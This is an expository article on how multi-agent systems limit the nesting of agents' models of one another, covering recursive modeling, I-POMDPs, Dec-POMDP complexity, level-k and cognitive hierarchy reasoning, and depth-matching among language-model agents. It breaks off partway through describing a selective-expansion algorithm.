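# Limiting what coordinating agents must model about one another

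## Nested models of other agents and why they grow

A nested model is an agent's model of another agent that itself contains a model of further agents, possibly including the first. Nested models come up in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs and robots acting in a shared environment. An agent often cannot tell which action is best until it has some idea of what the others will do, and the others may be in the same position. It then has to predict their predictions, and a model that follows this chain very far becomes too large for any computer. Since about 1990, researchers have looked for ways to keep the models small without making the agent's decisions much worse.

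*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. Many models involve no nesting. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and expects the same frequencies to continue. This works tolerably against an opponent with fixed habits, but less well against one that is adjusting its moves to the player's.

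### Two robots and two sites

Suppose that two robots must each drive to one of two sites, A or B, and cannot talk to each other. A robot gets 4 for being alone at A and 3 for being alone at B. If both go to A, each gets 1, and if both go to B, each gets 0. These are the first robot's payoffs:

| | Second robot goes to A | Second robot goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes to A | 1 | 4 |
| First robot goes to B | 3 | 0 |

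The second robot faces the same numbers with the roles exchanged.

The first robot is the subject agent, the one whose decision is at issue. Neither site is always best for it. If the second robot goes to A with probability p, then going to A is worth 4 − 3p on average to the first robot and going to B is worth 3p, so A is the better choice as long as p is below 2/3. But p depends on what the second robot expects the first to do, which may depend in turn on what the second thinks the first expects of it.

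An agent can predict what others will do without following this chain. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, compare three sources of predictions. An agent that communicates has to decide what to say and when, and whether to trust what it hears. One that relies on learned patterns of behaviour risks false expectations when the environment changes. Deeper models of the others can be more accurate, but they can take an extremely long time to evaluate.

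### A tree of payoff matrices

The Recursive Modeling Method (RMM) is the classic way to represent and solve such deeper models. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee formalized it in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (1995), after developing looser versions for coordinating robots in a nuclear reactor.

A payoff matrix like the one above lists the agents, the actions available to each, and a number for every combination of actions. The subject agent's own matrix is the root of a tree. Below it are one or more alternative models of the other agents, each with a probability of being correct. These models take three forms. An intentional model treats the other agent as rational and consists of that agent's own payoff matrix and any models it has of others, which add further branches to the tree. A sub-intentional model predicts behaviour without assuming rationality. For example,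 it may predict that an object will probably stay put if it is a piece of furniture. A no-information model gives every action the same probability, and the branch ends there.

RMM solves the tree from the leaves upwards. At each matrix it computes the expected payoff of every action a as

U(a) = Σ p(b) · u(a, b),

where b runs over the possible actions of the others, p(b) is the probability of b according to the models one layer down, and u(a, b) is the entry in the matrix. The method assumes that the agent at that matrix takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and it splits the probability equally if several actions tie. This prediction goes up to the next matrix. Where there are several alternative models of the same agent, their predictions go up as a weighted average.

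The smallest tree for the two sites has one layer, which holds the first robot's matrix with a uniform guess about the second robot beneath it. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for going to A and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for going to B, so the first robot drives to A. If the second robot runs the same calculation, it drives to A too, and each collects 1. A second layer would hold the first robot's model of the second robot's matrix, a third would hold the matrix that the first robot thinks the second attributes to it, and so on. The depth of nesting is the number of layers.

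In *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (2001), Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee give an example with two layers of modeling, in which one agent is unsure what the other knows. Two robotic vehicles gather information from observation points. Information from point P1 is worth 2, and information from the higher point P2 is worth 4. The first vehicle would spend 1 to reach P1 and 2 to reach P2, while the second, which is nearer to P2, would spend 2 and 1 respectively. Each vehicle gains the value of everything either one observes, minus what it spends on its own travel. Trees stand between the second vehicle and P2, so the first assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the second being aware of P2. It keeps two models of the second vehicle, one for each possibility, and both end in a uniform guess about what the first will do.

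In the model where the second vehicle is unaware of P2, driving to P1 has an expected payoff of 0. Staying put has an expected payoff of 1, because there is an even chance that the first vehicle will make the observation anyway, so the second vehicle stays put. In the model where it can see P2, the expected payoffs are 4/3 for P1, 11/3 for P2 and 2 for staying put, so it drives to P2. The first vehicle weights these models by 0.9 and 0.1, so it predicts that the second vehicle will stay put with probability 0.9 and drive to P2 with probability 0.1. At the root, the first vehicle's expected payoffs are therefore 1.4 for P1, 2 for P2 and 0.4 for staying put. It drives to P2 because the second vehicle is so unlikely to go there.

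Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the tree must end because an agent has only finite information about the others and runs out of it at some layer. Their approach differs from most game theory, which looks for equilibria (sets of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest) and usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They also use the limit on information to defend the uniform guess. Below the point where information ends, an infinite hierarchy of beliefs would have to treat all possibilities as equally likely at every further layer. They argue that this hierarchy contains no information, so a uniform distribution can replace it.

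That is plausible, but the guess is not fully neutral, because it depends on how someone lists the actions. Suppose two roads lead to site A and the first robot lists them as separate actions of the second robot. The uniform guess then puts probability 2/3 on A, which makes both sites worth exactly 2 and turns a clear preference into a tie, although the sites and payoffs have not changed.

### How fast the tree grows

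With one other agent and one model of it, the tree is just a chain, and d layers take d matrices. The trouble starts with the third agent. If there are n other agents, every matrix needs n matrices below it, one for each agent that its owner has to predict, and a tree of d layers contains

1 + n + n² + ... + n^(d−1)

matrices. For n = 3 that gives 1, 4, 13 and 40 matrices at one to four layers, and 29,524 at ten. Doubt about what the others know adds to the branching. If the subject agent, and every agent inside its models, keeps q alternative models of each of the others, then nq takes the place of n in the sum.

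The matrices also grow, since one for k agents with m actions each has m^k entries. Vidal and Durfee encountered both kinds of growth in the pursuit task, a standard test problem in which four predators on a grid try to surround a prey that moves at random. Each predator has five possible moves and the prey has four, so one matrix has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 2,500 entries, and the program has to simulate and score the resulting position for each entry. Because each predator models three others, four layers require 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 matrices, or 100,000 simulated positions, for one move by one predator.

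This was a serious burden in 1995. A modern processor handles it easily, but larger problems soon outgrow faster hardware. With ten agents and five moves each, every matrix has nearly 10 million entries, and a four-layer tree contains 820 matrices, or about 8 billion entries in all.

### Decisions that stretch over time

A payoff matrix describes a single choice, but most coordination takes many steps, and each agent sees only part of what is happening. The usual starting point for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes one agent acting alone. It specifies sets of states, actions, and observations, the probabilities with which actions change the state, the probabilities of the observations, and a reward. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and revises it after every action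 and observation. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation or history of observations. Two extensions of the POMDP to several agents dominate the literature, and they differ in where the difficulty arises.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, for an individual agent whose interests may or may not agree with those of the others. The main change from a POMDP is to the state. An interactive state pairs a state of the physical world with a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs about the world and about the first agent. Transitions, observations and rewards depend on the actions of both. Neither agent can directly change or observe the other's model, so each has to infer the other's beliefs from the effects of the other's actions.

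Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. An agent gains 10 for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. At each step it either opens a door or loses 1 to listen for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Once a second agent joins in, opening a door sends the tiger to a random side for the next step, and whatever the first agent had learned from growls becomes worthless. Creaks, which are 90 per cent reliable, hint at whether the other agent has just opened a door. So the first agent has reason to estimate how close the other is to opening one, which depends on the other's belief about the tiger. That belief can be any probability between 0 and 1, so a single nested belief is enough to produce a continuum of possible models, whereas the vehicle example had two.

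To make the calculation finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent as noise, which corresponds to a tree of one layer. A level-1 agent, whose tree has two layers, also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent. If each level contains at most M models, solving an I-POMDP of d layers means solving on the order of M^(d−1) POMDPs. Solving a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which in practice means exponential time in the worst case, and over an unlimited number of steps the problem is undecidable. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) points out that the set of candidate models also grows exponentially as the interaction continues.

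Removing the limit on depth creates another problem, because an unboundedly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's modelling of itself, which leads to the kind of self-reference that makes the halting problem unsolvable. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that agents of finite depth are only "boundedly optimal" and may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) models a team whose members share one reward but each see only their own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by the same components as a POMDP, except that each agent has its own actions and observations, and transitions and rewards depend on what all the agents do. A solution is a joint policy, which gives each agent a rule that maps its own history of observations to an action.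 Normally a planner computes the joint policy in advance and gives each agent its part. The agents then don't have to model one another while acting, so the nested beliefs are no longer explicit.

This makes planning harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It is therefore certain that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The best algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this depends on the widely held but unproved belief that NEXP-complete problems have no exponential-time algorithms.

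Their proof illustrates where the difficulty comes from. It starts from the puzzle of whether tiles can fill a very large square grid under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. In the team version, each of two agents learns the position of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team gets 0 if the two tiles pass a consistency check and −1 otherwise. Since neither agent knows which square the other saw, they can be sure of a 0 only if their policies contain the same valid tiling of the entire grid. Each agent's action after one observation therefore has to fit everything the other might do after any observation it could have had.

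Two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, acting for five steps, have 2⁶² joint policies to search, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Each agent's policy must fix an action for each of 31 histories (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so there are 2³¹ policies per agent. An agent acting alone can compress its history into a single belief, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that no such summary is available in general in a Dec-POMDP.

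These are worst cases, and some teams are much easier to plan for. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), if no agent's actions affect another's part of the world or another's observations, and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but far below NEXP.

### Keeping agents ignorant on purpose

In *Blissful Ignorance*, Durfee (1995) notes that to coordinate, an agent might need to know about itself, about the others, about how they see it, about how they think others see them, and so on. Taken to the extreme, reasoning with this knowledge could require more time and memory than the agent has. Durfee argues that much of the work on multi-agent systems has dealt with this problem by limiting the knowledge that agents have or need. On this view, a designer can make use of ignorance, provided that the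 agents are ignorant of the right things. *Practically Coordinating* (Durfee, 1999) extends the argument.

This is an interpretation of a research field, not a theorem, and it depends mostly on the proviso. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that an agent that explicitly models the other agent does at least as well as one that treats it as noise, and usually better. Ignoring the other agent's beliefs can therefore lead to worse decisions, even if it saves a lot of computation. In the two-site game, a fact that moves p from 0.2 to 0.5 is useless to the first robot because A is still the better choice, but a fact that moves p from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the decision.

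Designers have limited what agents must model in quite different ways. An agent can ignore beliefs nested below a certain depth, ignore models that could not change its decision, or treat models that lead to the same behaviour as one. It can summarise a crowd of other agents in a few numbers. It can also rely on a message, a convention, an abstract plan or a coordinator instead of predicting what others will do.

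### What a smaller model can cost

The natural measure of what an agent gives up by using reduced models is performance loss, the expected payoff with the full models minus the expected payoff with the reduced ones. This loss is relative to the full models, not the truth, so a method with no loss can still do badly if the full models were wrong about the other agent.

Some reductions provably cause no loss. Suppose the first robot holds a dozen models of the second, and each puts the probability of site A below 2/3. The first robot can discard any eleven and will still drive to A.

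Other reductions come with a loss bound, a proved upper limit on what the agent can lose. In the same game the difference in value between the two sites is 4 − 6p. If a reduced model gets p wrong by at most δ, the robot loses at most 6δ, so an error of 0.05 in the probability costs it at most 0.3. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove a bound for value iteration, an algorithm that looks one step further ahead in each round. Every round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. To bring the error down to ε, the algorithm needs

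N = log(Rmax / (ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ)

rounds, rounded up, where Rmax is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 66 rounds. The bound covers the error from looking only so many steps ahead. It does not cover the error from cutting off the nesting, which is a separate matter and generally a harder one.

Many reductions are supported only by test results. Vidal and Durfee's method for the pursuit task expanded about 4 matrices on average, compared with 40 in the full four-layer tree, and the predators caught the prey almost as quickly, averaged over 20 or more runs. This is good evidence about four predators on that grid, but it doesn't limit how much the same shortcut might worsen performance in another game.

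## Stopping at a fixed depth

The simplest way to keep a nested model small is to fix the number of layers in advance, which is called truncation. As in RMM, the subject agent starts with a simple guess at the bottom layer, usually a uniform one, and computes best responses from there up. Truncation cuts every branch at the same layer, unlike selective expansion, which deepens only the models that could change the decision.

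The agent's loss from stopping at a given layer is hard to predict. In some games the answer stops changing after a layer or two, and in others every new layer reverses it.

### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Economists have studied two forms of truncation as models of how people approach an unfamiliar game. In level-k reasoning, every player assumes the others are exactly one level below them. A level-1 player responds to a naive guess about what the others will do, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on, so the level equals the depth of nesting. According to the survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, the naive guess usually gives every action the same probability, and few if any people play that way. Most people appear to reason at level 1 or 2, and some perhaps at level 3.

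Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed the main alternative. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player who takes k steps of reasoning expects to meet a mixture of players who take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps. If f(h) is the actual share of players who take h steps, the player's belief about that share is

g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(k − 1)).

The player gets the relative sizes of the lower groups right but overlooks everyone at the same step or above. Camerer and colleagues assume f is a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the mean number of steps, τ. As k rises, players overlook fewer people, so their beliefs get closer to the truth. Level-k beliefs instead get worse as k rises, because a level-10 player expects everyone else to be at level 9, where there is hardly anybody.

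*Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) tested the mixture directly by asking some participants to predict how others had played. The predictions often allowed for a few naive players as well as players who best respond to naive play. This favours the cognitive hierarchy as an account of what people believe.

Stopping at a fixed depth is fairly harmless in a well-known guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player naively assumes the average will be 50 and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Each further level lowers the pick by another third, so extra levels matter less and less as the picks approach 0, the only equilibrium. Real groups average between 20 and 35, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would usually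 lose.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The researchers suggest 1.5 as a default for new games, but τ varies with the players. In guessing games, it was 3.7 for game theorists, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 1.0 for a group of chief executives.

Researchers have not settled why people stop so early. Camerer and colleagues point to the limits of working memory. The survey attributes it mainly to people's belief that others will go no further, although it calls the evidence inconclusive. If the survey's explanation is right, people might reason more deeply against a machine they expect to be sophisticated, and a depth measured between humans would be the wrong one to build into it.

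### Why the choice alternates

In the game with two robots and two sites, going to A is better if the other robot goes there with probability below 2/3. The table gives the probability that the first robot assigns to the other going to A at each depth, and the site the first robot then chooses. The cognitive hierarchy columns use τ = 1.5.

| Depth | Level-k: probability of A | Choice | Cognitive hierarchy: probability of A | Choice |
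|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 1.00 | B | 0.80 | B |
| 3 | 0.00 | A | 0.55 | A |
| 4 | 1.00 | B | 0.61 | A |
| 5 | 0.00 | A | 0.63 | A |

Under level-k reasoning, the choice alternates between A and B with each added level, however deep the reasoning goes. Two robots of equal depth choose the same site and get in each other's way, earning 1 each at A or nothing at B. Robots one level apart split up and earn 4 and 3. Two robots that tossed coins would average 2 each, so robots of equal depth do worse here than if they hadn't reasoned at all. Robots split up only when one depth is odd and the other even, so robots at depths 1 and 3 also choose the same site.

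This is bad news for anyone who hopes to buy accuracy with depth. If the other robot reasons at depth 100, a model of it cut to depth 98 predicts its choice correctly and one cut to depth 99 gets it exactly wrong. No loss bound for this game can shrink steadily as the model gets deeper. (The electronic mail game is a more famous case in which no finite number of layers has the effect of common knowledge.)

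With a cognitive hierarchy, the reversals stop at depth 3. All deeper robots put the probability of A somewhat below 2/3, so they all go to A. Their beliefs are stable, but they still collide with one another.

Differences in depth make coordination possible. If the robots' depths follow the same Poisson distribution, and those at depth 0 choose at random, 64 per cent of robots go to A, and two robots drawn at random end up at different sites 46 per cent of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each robot goes to A with probability 2/3, the figure is 44 per cent.

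The advantage can be larger. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* analyses two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. A firm earns a, which is more than 1, if it enters alone, 1 if it stays out while the other enters, and 0 otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, the probability that exactly one firm enters is 2a/(1 + a)², or 32 per cent for a = 4. If a share v of firms reason at odd levels and enter, while the rest reason at even levels and stay out, the probability is 2v(1 − v), or 50 per cent for an even split. The survey describes this coordination as an accidental by-product of how people think. A level-2 firm stays out because it expects a level-1 rival to enter, but it cannot tell whether its rival is level-1.

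In experiments with more players, the number of entrants rises smoothly as the market gets bigger. Camerer and colleagues point out that level-k reasoning instead implies a sudden jump when the market has room for half the players, because odd and even levels swap between entering and staying out at that point. According to the survey, however, level-k players who sometimes make mistakes, especially ones that barely lower their payoffs, would also produce a smoother curve.

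Depth matters much less when agents want to do the same thing. Suppose each of two players can take a safe payoff x or try for a joint project that pays 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. A level-1 player expects the other to choose the project half the time, and so chooses it if x is below 1/2. Every deeper player then does the same. With three players, the chance that two random partners both choose the project is only 1/4, so x must be below 1/4, but deeper players still make the same choice as level 1. Camerer and colleagues prove more generally that in the cognitive hierarchy, once a step of reasoning reaches an equilibrium strategy that involves no randomizing, all higher steps keep it, so an agent can stop there.

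### A planner whose cost grows slowly with depth

These models describe a single choice. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, extended the cognitive hierarchy to decisions that stretch over time. Their first method, the nested MDP, assumes that both agents always see the full state of the world. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP without the hidden information.)

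At depth 1, the subject agent treats the other's actions as random noise and solves an ordinary MDP. At greater depths, it expects the other agent to follow one of the policies already computed for lower depths. The designer can choose the probability of each, and they are equal by default. With h + 1 steps to go, the value of state s is

U_{h+1}(s) = max over u of Σ_v π̂(s, v) [R(s, u, v) + φ Σ_s′ T(s, u, v, s′) U_h(s′)].

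Here u is the subject agent's action, v is the other agent's, and π̂(s, v) is the predicted probability of v in state s. R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that the next state is s′, and φ is the discount factor. The maximizing action becomes the subject agent's policy for that state, and the other agent's models at the next depth can use it.

The random agent drops out of the mixture above depth 1, so the results differ slightly from those of Camerer and colleagues. With equal weights, the choices in the two-site game are still A, B, A at depths 1 to 3. At depth 4, the first robot assigns A a probability of exactly 2/3, and the two sites tie.

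The method takes little computation because no agent has hidden information. Each agent needs just one policy per level, which the program can compute once and reuse, so the models never branch into a tree. Hoang and Low number the levels from 0, so their level k is depth k + 1. To reach level k, the program solves 2k MDPs in total. Each takes h rounds for a plan of h steps, and each round compares every state with every possible next state. The total running time is O(kh|S|²), where |S| is the number of states. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the running time, whereas that of an I-POMDP grows exponentially with depth.

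Hoang and Low tested this at a simulated road intersection. An autonomous car drives north across a 7 × 7 grid while a second car, representing a human driver, heads east. Each car can slow down, go forward at normal speed in three directions, or go fast. Even this small problem needs more than 18,000 states, because a state records the positions and speeds of both cars. Each action adds a delay penalty of 1, and an accident adds a penalty of 100. Over 800 crossings, the cars that planned at depths 2 and 3 had lower average penalties than the car that planned at depth 1, which treated the other car as noise.

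The second car was driven by a script, not a human. The script estimated which moves were least likely to cause an accident if the autonomous car moved at random, and mostly chose among those. This is close to depth-1 reasoning, so the autonomous car had a nearly correct model of the second car when it reasoned at depth 2. The test confirms that predicting the other driver well is useful, but not that real drivers are this predictable.

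### Assuming that the other agent sees everything

Most agents cannot see the full state. Hoang and Low's second method, I-POMDP Lite, lets the subject agent be uncertain about the state but assumes that the other agent is not. It first solves the nested MDP to get a probability for each of the other agent's actions in each state. It then plans as in an ordinary POMDP, with a belief over physical states only, since the assumption removes the need to model the other agent's beliefs. If the planner works with a sample of |B| beliefs, its complexity is O(h|S|(k|S| + |B|²)), which is still polynomial.

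Hoang and Low justify the assumption with a theorem about agents at depth 1. If the other agent is almost certain of the state and its sensors and actions are almost perfectly reliable, then the value it assigns to each action is close to the value it would assign if it could see everything. They conjecture that its policy will usually be close too. The conjecture is reasonable but doesn't follow from the theorem, because a small difference in value can change the agent's choice when two actions are nearly tied.

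The assumption can lead to very poor decisions when information is scarce. In the game with the tiger behind one of two doors, an agent that could see the tiger would open the prize door at every step, and I-POMDP Lite would predict that the other agent does this. Since opening a door makes the tiger move, the subject agent would conclude that it could never hear two growls about the same position. Acting on a single growl has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the subject agent would keep listening forever, with a payoff of −1 per step.

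Hoang and Low also prove a loss bound:

loss ≤ 2ε|V|R_max [φ^(n−1) + (1/(1 − φ))(1 + 3φ|O|/(1 − φ))].

The loss is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the other agent's true strategy. The prediction error ε is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the true and predicted probabilities of the other agent's actions. |V| is the number of actions the other agent has, R_max is the subject agent's largest possible reward at one step, φ is the discount factor, n is the number of rounds of planning, and |O| is the number of different observations the subject agent can make.

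The bound is linear in ε, so halving the prediction error halves it, but it can still be too loose to be useful. Suppose φ = 0.95, there are 8 observations and 3 actions, rewards are between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, so no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point. The bound is then about 548. But rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so no policy can lose more than 20. With the other values unchanged, the bound is informative only if ε is below roughly 0.0004.

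It also takes the worst error over all states, including those the agents never reach. It describes the other agent's true strategy as a probability for each action in each physical state, which excludes agents that act on remembered observations.

The experimental results look much better than the bound. Hoang and Low tested I-POMDP Lite and an approximate I-POMDP planner, both at depth 2, in a game with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 observations. Each planner faced two kinds of opponent, one that saw only part of the state and one that saw all of it. Each contest lasted 40 steps, and the scores below are averages over 1,000 contests, with margins of ±1.4 to ±1.8 points.

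| Planner and number of steps planned ahead | Opponent sees part of the state | Opponent sees everything | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, 2 steps | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 seconds |
| I-POMDP, 3 steps | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| I-POMDP Lite, 1 step | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite, 3 steps | 17.40 | 24.23 | 0.45 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite, 10 steps | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 seconds |

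I-POMDP Lite did at least as well against the opponent that fitted the I-POMDP planner's assumptions, partly because it could look further ahead. The large gap in the third column arises because the opponent there sees everything, which is exactly what I-POMDP Lite assumes and contradicts the assumption built into the I-POMDP planner. An I-POMDP can in principle include models of well-informed opponents, so the gap reflects this planner's wrong assumption rather than a weakness of the framework.

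The games were also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain was the other's loss. Overestimating an opponent is often prudent, but doing the same with a partner can leave a job undone. For example, suppose the first of the two vehicles gathering information from points P1 and P2 assumed that the second could see P2. It would expect the second to drive there and would itself go to P1. But trees probably hide P2 from the second vehicle, so this assumption lowers the first vehicle's expected payoff from 2 to 1.4.

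### Matching the partner's depth

Language-model agents run into the alternation too. Earlier studies found that deeper reasoning about others does not reliably help these agents, and attributed this to overthinking or the models' limited ability. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to mismatched depths. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and intend, and an LLM is a large language model.) The paper calls two agents aligned if their depths differ by exactly one.

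The agents ran on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and the surrounding program fixed their depth. At depth 2, the language model first predicted a depth-1 partner's move and then chose a response. The experiments therefore measure what happens at a given depth, not how deeply language models reason when no depth is set.

Mu and colleagues tried depths 1 to 3 on four tasks and ran each pairing 30 times. In the first task, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and score 5 points each if they choose differently, for up to 75 points over 15 rounds. One version shows each agent the partner's last choice, and another shows a running count of past choices. In two navigation tasks, the agents must reach their own goals on a small grid without blocking each other. In the fourth task, they cook and deliver onion soup in a kitchen from the video game Overcooked.

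| Task | Aligned pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, last choice shown (points) | 75 | 0 |
| Two options, counts shown (points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Second grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 43.8 to 51 | 83.5 to 100 |

The two-option game works like the choice between the two sites. Each episode starts with both agents on the same option. An agent at depth 1 expects its partner to stay there, so it switches. An agent at depth 2 expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An agent at depth 3 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents at depth 1 switch together in every round and never score, whereas choosing by coin toss would have earned them 37.5 points on average.

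An agent rarely knows its partner's depth in advance, so Mu and colleagues built one that estimates it. The agent keeps three models of its partner, at depths 1, 2 and 3, and each predicts the partner's next move. The agent responds to one of these predictions, then gives a penalty point to every model that was wrong. One version, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the model with the fewest penalty points. The other, Hedge, makes a weighted random choice among the models and multiplies a model's weight by about 0.37 after each mistake.

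With partners of fixed depth, both versions did nearly as well as an aligned agent. Follow-the-Leader scored 75 points in the two-option game with partners at depths 1 and 3, and 70 with a partner at depth 2, a difference of one lost round. But two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together. They start with the same estimates, see the same history and revise their estimates in the same way, so they keep making the same choice. Two Hedge agents scored 68 when they saw the last choice and 64 when they saw the counts, because random draws eventually separate them. When both agents estimate depth, they can therefore tie in their estimates, and breaking that tie still takes some chance or some difference between them.

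Hedge guarantees that, over T rounds with N imaginary partners, its expected number of extra wrong predictions compared with the best single imaginary partner grows no faster than √(T log N). This holds if the designer tunes the learning rate to the number of rounds, but Mu and colleagues set it to 1. The guarantee also covers only predictions, not the points that the pair earns together.

The adaptive agent also worked with partners that were not language models. In Overcooked, it mostly classified a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning as depth 1. In a tournament among all the agent types, its two versions averaged 48 and 49 steps to deliver the soup, compared with 56 to 65 for language-model agents of fixed depth. But the reinforcement-learning agent took 49 steps, so estimating depth gave no clear advantage over ordinary training.

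Alignment matters less when there are more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues tested a version with three options, where a pair scores whenever its choices differ, and also made the language model's output more random. Misaligned pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. The aligned pair at depths 2 and 3 earned 46.5 when it saw only the last choice, less than the average of 50 expected from random choices. Because the experiment changed both the number of options and the randomness, it cannot separate their effects.

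### How much each layer adds

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured the value of extra layers by letting simulated players compete. They used four zero-sum games: rock–paper–scissors, two variants with five moves, and a bidding game in which each player spends five numbered tokens one at a time. A player at depth 1 expects the opponent to go on playing as before. Deeper players also look at the game from the opponent's side, and they can fall back on shallower reasoning when it predicts better.

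Players at depths 2 and 3 clearly beat opponents one level shallower. The advantage of depth 4 over depth 3 was slim, and depth 5 added little or nothing. The results were much the same in a game with five moves, so the small number of moves in rock–paper–scissors does not seem to explain this. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that an opponent at depth 3 cannot make sense of a player at depth 4, so all its predictions fail. It loses confidence in them and returns to simple play, then starts to predict well and goes deeper again. These constant changes make the opponent hard for the deeper player to exploit.

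In simple games, remembering more of the opponent's past moves helped more than modelling the opponent's mind. Extra depth helped more in the bidding game, where players must plan ahead. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, also found that depths 2 and 3 improved agents' trades when their interests partly conflicted, with diminishing returns after that.

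In cooperative tasks, added depth can help or hurt. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender and a receiver who each have to move a token to a target square on a 3 × 3 grid. Only the sender knows the targets, and it can communicate only through the path its own token takes. The pair plays until it has succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. When both agents were at depth 1, they failed 771 times on average before finishing. With the receiver at depth 2, the average fell to 49, but with the sender at depth 2 as well, it rose to 139.

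In a second version, senders preferred paths that passed through the receiver's target, as human senders tend to do. A sender at depth 1 and a receiver at depth 2 then failed only 7 times. A sender at depth 3 never failed with a receiver at depth 2 or 3, because it could work out how the receiver would read each path and avoid the ambiguous ones. So two agents of equal depth can sometimes coordinate. Here their roles differ and the sender moves first, an asymmetry that the two robots lack.

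Evidence on people suggests that depth of reasoning also depends on the kind of game. *Individual Decision-Making in Uncertain and Large-Scale Multi-Agent Environments* (Doshi and Goodie, 2009) reports that people attribute deeper reasoning to others in simple, realistic and competitive settings than earlier, less competitive experiments had suggested. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) fits I-POMDPs with four layers to data from such games. The participants believed they were playing a person, but their opponent was a program that reasoned at one of three depths.

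The best-fitting models allowed for errors and for slow learning about the opponent. They predicted the participants' scores far better than a form of fictitious play, which only counts past moves. Their mean squared error was 0.0014, against 0.0123 for fictitious play, when people faced the shallowest opponent, and 0.0009 against 0.0082 when they faced the deepest. This is good evidence that people can reason several layers deep in a simple, strictly competitive game, but much weaker evidence about what a robot should expect from a person trying to cooperate with it.

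## Expanding only the models that could change the decision

A fixed depth limit treats every branch of the tree alike, even though many of the nested models may not affect the agent's action. Vidal and Durfee designed a version of RMM that builds the tree one matrix at a time. It adds a matrix only if doing so seems likely to change the agent's action and improve the payoff enough to justify the computing time.

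### How the algorithm chooses a model

The search starts with the subject agent's own payoff matrix and a uniform guess about each of the other agents, which together give a provisional choice of action. Each guess is a leaf that the agent could expand, meaning that it could replace the guess with that agent's own matrix. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. For each leaf, look up the strategy that an expansion would probably reveal. The estimate comes from a table of earlier results in similar situations.
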